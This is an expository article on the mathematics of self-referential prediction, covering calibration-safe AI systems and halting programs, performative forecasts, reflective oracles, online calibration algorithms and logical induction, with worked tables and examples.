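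A system could also reply, "If I am calibration-safe, this program halts at least 99% of the time." That statement is true, and the system can prove it using the same four cases a person uses. The reply doesn't make the program loop, because the program responds only to a plain "halts". The formal definition doesn't include conditional statements, so this reply would count as "don't know".

A user who trusts the system can add the missing premise and conclude that the program halts, so loses very little. This is safe because the program does not consult the user. If the system added the premise itself and replied "halts" with any positive probability, the premise would become false.

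### Whether people have the same limits

People are in the same position when a program's behavior depends on their answer. Suppose a program emails an engineer called Alice the question "Will this program halt?" It loops forever if she says yes, and halts if she gives any other reply or none within a day. Alice can't correctly say yes, but her colleague Bob can if he is sure that she never makes a false claim.

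This example bears on an older dispute about whether human mathematical insight goes beyond what any machine can do. The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, argued that it does, because people can see the truth of statements that Gödel showed a formal system cannot prove. Critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, and that without this certainty they have the same kind of gap as the machine.

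Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly claim less than Lucas and Penrose. They compare people with systems that are accurate and trusted, and do not argue that human reasoning is superior in general. The case of Alice and Bob shows why this narrower claim holds despite the dispute. An outsider who trusts the machine or person they consult has a premise that the machine or person can't act on.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

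A system also needs to be able to say "don't know" in ordinary arithmetic. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that receive the same problem in different words. A system reasons consistently if it answers correctly however the problem is phrased.

In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates, and the system has to find the shortest total treatment time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should receive only the faster treatment, for two seconds. The question may give the rates as plain fractions or as short computer programs that produce closer and closer approximations.

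Suppose both approximations stay at 1/2 for as long as the system checks. The rates may be exactly equal, in which case any division of the dose is equally good, or they may differ in a later digit, in which case only one answer is right. A system that must always answer has to stop checking eventually.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system that always answers and accepts every phrasing gets infinitely many of these questions wrong, however much time and memory it has. The paradox is that some specialised system answers them all correctly if each problem comes in only one phrasing. A system that reasons consistently and never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes say "I don't know".

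Bastounis and colleagues' proof resembles Panigrahy and Sharan's in that it shows how to write questions on which a given system fails, using code that includes the system's own program. If that code is in MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's program. However, the problems themselves are strictly easier than the halting problem, and the proof does not rely on Turing's theorem.

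The two results also differ in whether a system can avoid abstaining by taking more time. Bastounis and colleagues describe a system that takes a time limit along with each question. Within that limit, it either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know". If the question has only one right answer, the system always gives it when the limit is long enough. More time doesn't help a calibration-safe system with the self-referential program, because the program waits for the system's reply, however long that takes, and then acts against it.

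Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that such an AI system can't be "almost sure". They consider a second, randomised system that checks the first one's answers. If the checker is right more than half the time on every question in some collection, a programmer can turn it into a deterministic checker that is always right on that collection. In outline, the new checker goes through the possible results of the old one's coin tosses until more than half of the total probability supports one verdict. A checker that was right 70% of the time on every question would therefore be enough to build one that is always right, which is impossible for some questions.

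## When a question about the predictor itself has a calibrated answer

Whether a question has a calibrated answer depends on how the outcome changes with the claimed probability. A calibration-safe system can never reply "halts" about the self-referential program in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, but it can be exactly right about a program that queries it once and does the opposite of the reply.

### The response function

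Suppose a system claims probability p for some event, and the event happens with frequency R(p). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, calls R the response function. A claim is exactly calibrated when R(p) = p, and such a p is a self-consistent answer. With a tolerance of 0.25, any p within 0.25 of R(p) counts as calibrated.

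For questions about halting, p is the frequency with which the system replies "halts". A system that never abstains replies "does not halt" with frequency 1 − p, and both clauses of the formal definition then reduce to the condition that R(p) is within 0.25 of p. The table gives the response functions of four programs for such a system.

| Program | R(p) | Self-consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a random whole number from 1 to 10, stops if it is 6 or less and otherwise loops | 0.6 | 0.6 |
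| Queries the system once and does the opposite of the reply | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| Compares the system with a fair coin for as long as necessary, then loops if "halts" is more common than heads and stops if it is less common | At least 0.99 for p below 0.5, at most 0.1 at 0.5, at most 0.01 above | None |
| Queries the system three times and does what most of the replies predict | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

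In most questions, as in the first row, the claim doesn't affect the outcome, so the right answer is the frequency. The next two programs are self-defeating because they halt less often when the system replies "halts" more often. Traffic forecasts can also be self-defeating. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a service predicts light traffic on a route and drivers switch to it, making it busier.

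The last program makes the system's prediction self-fulfilling. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the example of bank runs, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. The program halts if the system always replies "halts", and loops if the system always replies "does not halt". Both replies are exactly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer either, even if one outcome is harmful.

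A program can even make every claim about it correct. If it queries the system once and does what the reply predicts, it halts with the same probability p that the system replies "halts", whatever p is. A system that replies by tossing a coin and one that always replies "halts" are then both exactly calibrated, but only the second system's replies help someone predict what the program will do. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts that influence outcomes can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

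### The debate on public predictions

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered this argument for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered it for elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can.

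Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. Some of them prefer underdogs, so her support falls by a quarter of a point for each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast. If a newspaper publishes the private forecast of 60%, she gets 57.5%. If it publishes 58%, she loses two points and gets 58%. So a correct public forecast exists, though it differs from the correct private one.

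Such a forecast always exists if the response function R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, and the diagonal runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the graph must touch the diagonal somewhere. This follows from the intermediate value theorem. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to several quantities at once.

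Finding the right forecast is a separate problem. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the voters who prefer underdogs believe the newspaper, the correct figure in the example rises from 58% to about 58.9%. Grunberg and Modigliani nevertheless concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were "those of private predictions".

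Later work qualified this conclusion. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera, however, found that if nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible.

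Continuity is a reasonable assumption about millions of voters, but it can fail for one person. Suppose a contrarian votes exactly when the published probability that he will vote is below 50%. R(p) is then 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every other p. Because of this jump at 0.5, R(p) never equals p, so no published probability is right.

Perdomo shows that forecasters can deal with such jumps by choosing their forecasts at random. He proves that they can efficiently learn forecasts that pass a chosen collection of calibration tests, and his proof doesn't assume that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. The tests compare weighted averages of forecasts and outcomes. For example, over many elections, a forecaster could publish 49% before half of them and 51% before the other half. The contrarian votes in half the elections, and the average forecast is 50%, so the forecasts are right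 overall. But the contrarian votes every time the forecast is 49% and never when it is 51%, so the forecasts would fail a test that included only those at 49%.

### Limited and unlimited queries

The contrarian can read the published probability, but under the formal definition of calibration-safe a program has to infer p from the system's replies.

Suppose a program queries the system twice and stops unless both replies are "halts". If the replies are independent, both are "halts" with probability p², so R(p) = 1 − p². The self-consistent answer is about 0.618, because 1 − 0.618² is also about 0.618.

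The same reasoning covers any program that makes at most a fixed number of independent queries. Each possible sequence of replies has a probability that is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. After each sequence, the program's chance of halting doesn't depend on p. R(p) is the sum of these chances, weighted by the probabilities of the sequences, so it is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous. By the intermediate value theorem, a self-consistent answer always exists. Panigrahy and Sharan don't discuss limited queries, but this result follows directly from their definition.

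Suppose a program queries the predictor an odd number of times and does the opposite of what most replies predict. Replying "halts" exactly half the time is always self-consistent, but the range of frequencies within the tolerance of 0.25 shrinks as the number of queries grows, so a calibrated answer becomes harder to give.

| Number of queries | Frequency of "halts" within tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
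| 3 | 39.9% to 60.1% |
| 101 | 47.1% to 52.9% |
| 10,001 | 49.7% to 50.3% |

With no limit on the number of queries, as in Panigrahy and Sharan's coin comparison, R(p) jumps at one half and the range disappears.

A program that contains the system's code doesn't need to sample. Suppose the system makes its random choices by tossing coins. The program runs the system on each possible sequence of tosses. It adds up the probability of the sequences that produce "halts" and, separately, the probability of those that produce any other reply. It loops forever as soon as the first total exceeds one half, and stops as soon as the second does. If p is exactly 0.5, neither total ever exceeds one half, so the program runs forever. R(p) is therefore exactly 1 when p is below 0.5 and exactly 0 otherwise, so the gap between p and R(p) is always at least 0.5.

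Bastounis and colleagues used the same method to remove the randomness from a checker. Here it gives a simpler proof that, for any calibration-safe system that always finishes running, there is a program that halts but about which the system can't reply "halts". The program makes no random choices, so it halts every time instead of at least 99% of the time. The method is too slow to use in practice, because if the system tosses 100 coins, there are about 10³⁰ sequences to check.

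A company could therefore ensure that self-consistent answers exist by keeping the system's code secret and allowing each program a fixed number of queries. This would not be enough if the system stated its probabilities as numbers, because a program could stop if the number is below 50% and loop otherwise. No single number would then be right, as with the contrarian voter.

A system that makes random choices can still give a nearly calibrated answer by stating 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The program makes its own query, so the number it receives is independent of the number the user receives. It halts in half its runs, and each number is within one point of the true frequency. This doesn't work for the contrarian voter, because he reacts to the same number that everyone else reads.

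### Answers the system cannot find or give

A self-consistent answer only helps a system that can produce it. A deterministic system, for example, has to abstain even on the program that queries it once and does the opposite. A language model can vary its replies but may not control how often it gives each one. If it replied "halts" 85% of the time, as in the coin-flip experiment described earlier, the same program would halt in only 15% of runs.

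The system may also be unable to work out the response function. Suppose a program queries the system once. If the reply is "halts", the program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it stops only if it finds one. If the reply is anything else, the program stops. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, the search never ends, so R(p) = 1 − p. The system should then reply "halts" about half the time, and can do so at most 62.5% of the time and stay within tolerance. If the conjecture is false, the program always halts, and the system must reply "halts" at least 75% of the time. No frequency is within tolerance in both cases. A self-consistent answer exists in each case, but a system that can't settle the conjecture can't determine which answer is correct.

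### A probability function that describes itself

Logicians faced a similar problem with the sentence "This sentence is false", which is true if and only if it is false. Alfred Tarski used it in the 1930s to prove that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. One standard response is to define truth for each language in a richer language. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but this sets no limit on how many sentences lack a truth value.

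In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the mathematics of advanced AI, announced a third approach in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. In the paper, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself.

Ideally, P would describe its own values exactly, assigning probability 1 to "P(φ) is between a and b" if and only if that statement is true. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no function can do this. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, then G is true, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is 1, then G is false, so P(G) cannot be 1.

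Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only half of the requirement. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that it is, but the reverse need not hold. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, P would have to assign probability 1 to G, and if it were 0.4, P would have to assign probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3.

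The contradiction disappears when P(G) is 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is between 0.29 and 0.31, and to the same statement for any narrower range around 0.3. But the weaker requirement doesn't fix the probability of the statement that P(G) is below 0.3, so that probability can also be 0.3.

The response function for G jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.3, as the contrarian voter's does at 0.5. Leaving the probability open at that point fills the jump with a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at 0.3. The general proof that a suitable P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions that return a set of values rather than a single value.

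The answer of 0.3 is consistent with P's other values, but it isn't calibrated on each input. P(G) is 0.3, which is not below 0.3, so G is false. The right probability for a false sentence is 0, so the error is 0.3, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.25.

P obeys the weaker requirement, but it also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives a stronger result for a version of the requirement stated inside the language. P can't assign positive probability to the conjunction of that version and the statement that its own probabilities are coherent.

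There is another drawback for questions about programs. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any such P assigns all its probability to non-standard models, which are interpretations of arithmetic that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In some of these models, a program that actually runs forever counts as halting after one of these extra numbers of steps.

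Finally, no algorithm can compute P, whereas logical induction is computable. P assigns 1 to every sentence that the underlying theory proves and 0 to every sentence that it refutes. An algorithm that approximated P to within 0.1 could therefore tell provable sentences from refutable ones, and no algorithm can do that for theories that include basic arithmetic.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query but not inspect. A program can ask it whether some program M returns 1 with probability above a threshold q. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above q and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

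One example is a program that asks an oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the reply is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always replied "yes", the program would never return 1, and if it always replied "no", the program would always return 1, so either reply would be wrong. But if the oracle replies "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that threshold the oracle may reply at random.

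A program that queries the oracle without limit doesn't defeat it either. Suppose a program compares the oracle's replies about the program with flips of a fair coin, and returns 0 if "yes" is more common than heads and 1 if it is less common. If the oracle replies "yes" exactly half the time, then in at least 90% of runs the comparison never ends and the program returns nothing.

Fallenstein and colleagues' basic definition covers only programs that finish with probability 1, so it places no requirement on this reply. Their stronger definition, for programs that may not finish, requires the oracle to reply "yes" if M returns 1 with probability above q, and "no" if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − q. With q at 0.5, neither condition applies because the program returns each value in at most 10% of runs.

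The oracle can handle the tie because the question is about what the program returns, but a calibration-safe system fails on the same tie because it has to predict whether the program halts. Fallenstein and colleagues stress that their oracles are not halting oracles. If an oracle's replies split evenly at a threshold of 0.5, the program could return 1 in half its runs, or it could almost never finish.

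They developed these oracles for game theory. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so either player loses if the other predicts their choice. If both players are programs that use a reflective oracle to choose their best action, each chooses heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

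Conversely, anyone who can compute a Nash equilibrium can find self-consistent oracle replies for a finite set of programs that always finish, ask only about one another and make a limited number of queries. Each program's probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's reply frequencies, as it was for limited queries to an AI system. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn these polynomials into a finite game whose Nash equilibria give suitable frequencies.

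No ordinary program that always finishes can do the oracle's job for every program. If one could, a second program could include its code and run it on possible sequences of coin tosses until it had covered 90% of the probability. The second program could then find which reply about itself was more common and return the value that made that reply wrong. Because the second program always finishes and always returns the same value, the first would have to give a definite reply about it, but either reply would be false. The oracle avoids this contradiction only because programs can't inspect how it works.

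*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct strategies that are limit-computable, which is weaker than being computable. A program can produce guesses that converge to such a strategy, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

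## Calibration over a long run of self-referential questions

A single question about the predictor may have no self-consistent answer. But a system that reviews programs every day makes many predictions, and a company can judge them together, as it would a weather forecaster's. The system can sometimes be calibrated on average even if somebody writes every program to defeat it.

Suppose the company receives a new program each day. The system states the probability that the program will delete a file, the program runs for at most an hour, and the system then learns what happened. The time limit ensures there is always an outcome to learn from.

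### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In 1982 Dawid asked what a forecaster should believe about his own calibration. Dawid's forecaster is coherent, meaning his probabilities obey the laws of probability. He has one probability distribution over everything that might happen, and each day he uses it to forecast the probability of rain given all he has learned so far.

Dawid allows any rule for selecting days, as long as each day is included or excluded before its weather is known. He then compares the share of selected days that were wet with the average forecast for them. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster's own distribution gives probability 1 to the gap between these two numbers shrinking to zero. For example, the forecaster is certain that in the long run it will rain on about 30% of the days for which he says 30%.

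This is because each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome. Given the past, he expects the next error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast) to be zero on average. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, so they mostly cancel. After 10,000 selected days, the standard deviation of their sum is at most 50, so the standard deviation of the average error is at most half a percentage point.

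Dawid found this result troubling. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one assigns zero probability to staying miscalibrated forever. If it rains on 80% of the days for which he said 30%, he can't correct later forecasts for this, because they already take his whole record into account. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other. To have a probability distribution over everything he might observe, a forecaster would have to decide in advance how he would react to every possible discovery, which no person could do. Kadane did not find it unreasonable that someone who had done so would expect to learn eventually.

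The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, and he may be wrong. Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution would be calibrated whatever the weather did.

### Ten rounds against a deterministic forecaster

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question by letting the weather depend on the forecast. In his example, if the forecast is 50% or lower, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast, so a forecast of 30% makes it 80%. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 80% makes it 20%. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so the forecaster is never calibrated.

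Dawid gave a simpler version the same year, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A program can do the same by reading the system's stated probability that the program will delete a file, and deleting the file exactly when that probability is below 50%.

The table shows ten days on which the company receives such a program. The system uses a rule that Dawid gives as an example of coherent forecasting. If r of the first n programs deleted a file, the next forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is the right forecast for someone who thinks the outcomes are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and initially considers every bias equally likely.

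| Day | Deletions so far | Forecast | File deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | No |
| 2 | 0 | 33.3% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | No |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | No |
| 6 | 2 | 42.9% | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 50% | No |
| 8 | 3 | 44.4% | Yes |
| 9 | 4 | 50% | No |
| 10 | 4 | 45.5% | Yes |

The average forecast is about 46%, which is close to the actual rate of 50%. But every program that receives a forecast below 50% deletes a file, and none that receives 50% does. The absolute errors add up to 5.4 over the ten days, an average of 54 percentage points per forecast.

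The outcomes alternate, but the system can't benefit from noticing this, because if it said 0% on day 11, the program would delete a file. Every deterministic forecaster has an average error of at least 50 points against such programs, because each forecast is wrong by at least that much, and repeated forecasts of the same number are always wrong in the same direction.

### How randomising restores calibration

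Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who makes random choices can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together in the long run, whatever an opponent does. The opponent knows the forecaster's procedure and everything that has happened so far, but has to choose each outcome before seeing that day's forecast. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), the result was so surprising that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

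The forecaster doesn't need much randomness. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an algorithm that chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, so only the last digit is hidden from the opponent.

Suppose the system may state only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each probability it keeps a balance: the number of deletions on days when it stated that probability, minus the number it predicted for those days. A positive balance means the probability has been too low. The balance at 0% can never be negative, and the balance at 100% can never be positive. So either some probability has a balance of zero, and the system can state it, or there are two neighbouring probabilities where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

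Say the balance is +3 at 40% and −3 at 50%. The system tosses a coin to decide which of the two to state.

| Outcome | If the system stated 40% | If the system stated 50% | Average change in total imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deleted | Imbalance grows by 0.6 | Imbalance shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
| No deletion | Imbalance shrinks by 0.4 | Imbalance grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

The total imbalance grows by 0.05 on average, half the distance between the two forecasts, whatever the opponent chooses. An opponent who could see the forecast would delete a file after 40% and not after 50%, raising the average growth to 0.55. When the two balances differ in size, a weighted coin limits the growth of the sum of their squares in the same way.

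A finer grid reduces this growth, but it leaves fewer days for each forecast, so chance has more effect. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains that with m possible forecasts and T days, the error from the grid's spacing is about T/m and the error from chance is about √(mT). The two are equal when m is about the cube root of T, which gives a total error of about $T^{2/3}$.

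### Hart's minimax argument

In 1995 Hart found a short proof that such a procedure exists. It starts with a forecaster who knows the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices. Each day he can work out the true chance of rain and round it to the nearest 10%, so he says 70% only when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, random variation adds an error of at most about 5 points, so it rains on between 60% and 80% of the days when he says 70%.

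So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in any finite game where players may choose at random, this implies that one strategy is good against all opponents. With finitely many days and possible forecasts, the forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that works against every opponent. The inference can fail when players can't randomise. In matching pennies, for example, each fixed choice by one player has a winning reply, but no fixed choice wins against everything.

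The argument also shows how many days are enough to reach a given average error. With N possible forecasts over T days, rounding contributes an average error of at most 1/(2N), and chance contributes at most ½√(N/T). If T is at least N³, the expected total is at most 1/N. For an average error of 10 percentage points, 1,000 days are enough, and for 1 percentage point, a million are enough. The proof doesn't construct the forecasting strategy, but Foster's algorithm does.

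### Programs that can see the forecast

These guarantees assume that the opponent can't see the forecaster's random choice in time to react to it. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes an opponent who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. A program that consults the predictor may or may not fit this description.

If the program runs its own copy of the system with fresh coin tosses, the assumption holds, because the forecast it gets is independent of the one the company receives. The program may also calculate the probability of every possible forecast and choose the worst outcome for the system. The theorem still applies, provided that the system can compute its next forecast from past outcomes alone, without running the program. Perdomo's results on forecasts that change social outcomes rest on the same fact. A public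 that reacts to forecasts is another such opponent, as long as its reaction doesn't depend on the hidden random choice.

The assumption fails if the program can read the number given to the company or reproduce the system's coin tosses. Software often takes its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a stored value called a seed, and a program that has the seed can compute them all. The company's behaviour can also reveal the forecast. If the company runs programs with low forecasts on its live system and the rest on a test machine, a program that can tell the machines apart can work out whether its forecast was low.

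In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) offer smooth calibration as a weaker standard for forecasts that leak in this way. It pools nearby forecasts, treating 49.9% and 50.1% as nearly the same claim. They prove that deterministic procedures can guarantee smooth calibration even if the opponent knows each forecast in advance.

The calibration distance is the smallest total change that makes a set of forecasts perfectly calibrated. For the ten days in the table, forecasts of 50% every day would have been perfectly calibrated with five deletions. Raising the five lower forecasts to 50% takes a total change of only 0.44, compared with an ordinary calibration error of 5.4. If the same pattern continued for 1,000 days, the total change would be about 1.5 and the ordinary error would exceed 500.

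Smooth calibration is less useful to someone who acts on a sharp threshold. In the earlier example, a lost file costs $1,000, and the company pays an engineer $50 to read a program if the chance of a deletion is above 5%. Suppose each program deletes a file exactly when the system's stated chance is below 5%. A smoothly calibrated system would end up stating numbers very close to 5%, and just below it for about one program in twenty. The company would leave exactly those programs unread and lose a file every time. Including the engineer's fees for the other programs, this would cost an average of $97.50 per program, while reading every program would cost $50. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) therefore recommends smooth calibration for users whose decisions change gradually with the forecast.

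### How quickly the error can shrink

For more than two decades, nobody improved on a total calibration error of about $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ forecasts. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible but did not calculate it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629. Dagan and colleagues also constructed an opponent who forces an exponent of at least 0.54389 without seeing the earlier forecasts.

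The table applies these results to a million forecasts. It ignores constant factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Measure | Result | Growth of total error | At a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | Achievable, Foster and Vohra | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Ordinary calibration | Achievable, Dai and Fishelson | $T^{0.6629}$ | about 9,500 |
| Ordinary calibration | Unavoidable, Dagan and colleagues | $T^{0.54389}$ | about 1,800 |
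| Smooth calibration | Achievable and unavoidable, Ji and Gu | √T | 1,000 |

The recent improvement amounts to about a twentieth of a percentage point per forecast at this scale, so it matters more to theory than to practice. It also relies on a minimax argument, which doesn't provide an efficient procedure. Zhang found a procedure that improves on $T^{2/3}$ by an unspecified amount and runs in time polynomial in $T$. The bound on its running time grows slightly faster than $T^{7/2}$, which is more than 10²¹ steps for a million forecasts.

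A company can do better if it accepts a fixed tolerance. Gupta and Ramdas report that randomised forecasters can make the average error in excess of that tolerance shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, and they prove that no faster rate is possible in general.

Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove that smooth calibration error must grow as √T over T forecasts. A forecaster who always says 50% typically builds up an error of about √T, but he can keep the smooth error far smaller by adjusting each forecast slightly to offset past errors. Ji and Gu counter this strategy with an opponent who raises the chance of the event whenever it has happened more often than the forecasts predicted. To catch up, the forecaster must then overstate an already high chance, which adds to the smooth calibration error. They also cite a deterministic forecaster, published in 2025,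 whose calibration distance never exceeds 2√T + 1. Over a million forecasts, that is about 0.2 percentage points per forecast, even if the opponent reads each forecast before choosing the outcome.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Foster's algorithm uses only past forecasts and outcomes, not the programs themselves, so it would work equally well on rain or football results. A system that does not understand code can therefore pass a calibration test on programs, and a good calibration record is no evidence that a system understands them.

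Foster and Vohra's result is stronger than the observation that a forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the base rate. That method requires knowing the base rate and fails if it changes, while their forecaster works without knowing the rate, however it changes.

A harder test of this kind may not help. Suppose a test lasts a fixed number of days and gives anyone who states the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing. Then, for every strategy nature might follow, a forecaster who knows that strategy has at least that chance. By the minimax theorem, a single randomised forecaster has about the same chance of passing whatever strategy nature follows. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, cite a 2003 paper by the economist Alvaro Sandroni as a generalisation of Hart's argument in this direction. A forecaster can therefore fool an examiner who sees only forecasts and outcomes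 and is unwilling to fail an expert, without knowing nature's strategy.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is more informative than checking whether each is calibrated. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on every wet day and 0% on every dry day is calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%. But Foster and Hart (2023) show that the first has a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0, while the second has a score of 0.25. They also prove that a forecaster can use another's forecasts to improve on the other's Brier score by the full amount of the other's calibration error. A company can therefore correct a system's miscalibrated forecasts without losing the information in them.

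A system can also withhold information and still be calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a sender whose forecasts a receiver accepts as long as they pass a calibration test. Truthful forecasts pass, and so do coarser ones that group different cases under one probability. Suppose a system can identify the four programs in a hundred that will delete a file. If it reports which four, the engineer reads them for $200. If it instead reports a 4% chance for all hundred, it is still calibrated, but every forecast is below the company's threshold, so the engineer reads none of the programs and the company loses $4,000.

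### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues require more of a reasoner than a good track record. Their reasoner assigns a price to each mathematical sentence every day. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 80%. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

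This standard penalises ignorance. If a list alternates between true and false sentences, a reasoner that assigns 50% to each is calibrated, but a trader who notices the pattern can buy each true one for 50 cents and collect a dollar. Similarly, if a program can quickly list an endless series of theorems, their prices must approach one dollar, even if proving each one takes far longer than the time available that day. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying theorems below their value.

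*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires the amount a trader buys to change continuously with the prices. This rules out a strategy that buys everything at 49.99 cents and sells everything at 50. The requirement serves the same purpose as pooling nearby forecasts in smooth calibration. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which the traders together can't profit, and an algorithm can approximate those prices closely enough.

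Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is calibrated in the long run on any list of sentences that a computer can generate efficiently, provided the underlying theory can prove or refute each one. If the inductor assigns probabilities near 80% to infinitely many sentences on the list, and the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80%. The same holds for other ways of selecting sentences, as long as a computer can carry out the selection efficiently and the selection varies continuously with the probabilities.

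The share of true sentences may never settle. In one of their examples, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true or false together, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but a large true group raises the share, and a larger false group later lowers it. The theorem then guarantees only that the share keeps coming back close to the stated probability.

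The result on self-reference is called paradox resistance. Suppose the nth sentence in a list is "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50%." If the price were 45% or less on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could buy each for at most 45 cents and collect a dollar. If the price were 55% or more infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore approach 50%, and with any other threshold p between 0 and 1, it approaches p.

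The same problem arises with a program that computes the logical inductor's price on day n for the sentence "this program halts", then halts if the price is below 50% and loops forever otherwise. Computing the price always takes finite time, and for large n the price is close to 50%. But the program either halts or doesn't, so the price is wrong by about 50 points. If every number a system states about a program must be within 25 points of the truth, the system has to abstain here.

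The logical inductor can answer these questions because its guarantee applies to the list as a whole. If the share of true sentences settles, it settles at 50%, and the errors on individual sentences cancel. With a threshold of 90%, about nine in ten sentences would be true, with prices about 10 points too low, and the rest would be false, with prices about 90 points too high.

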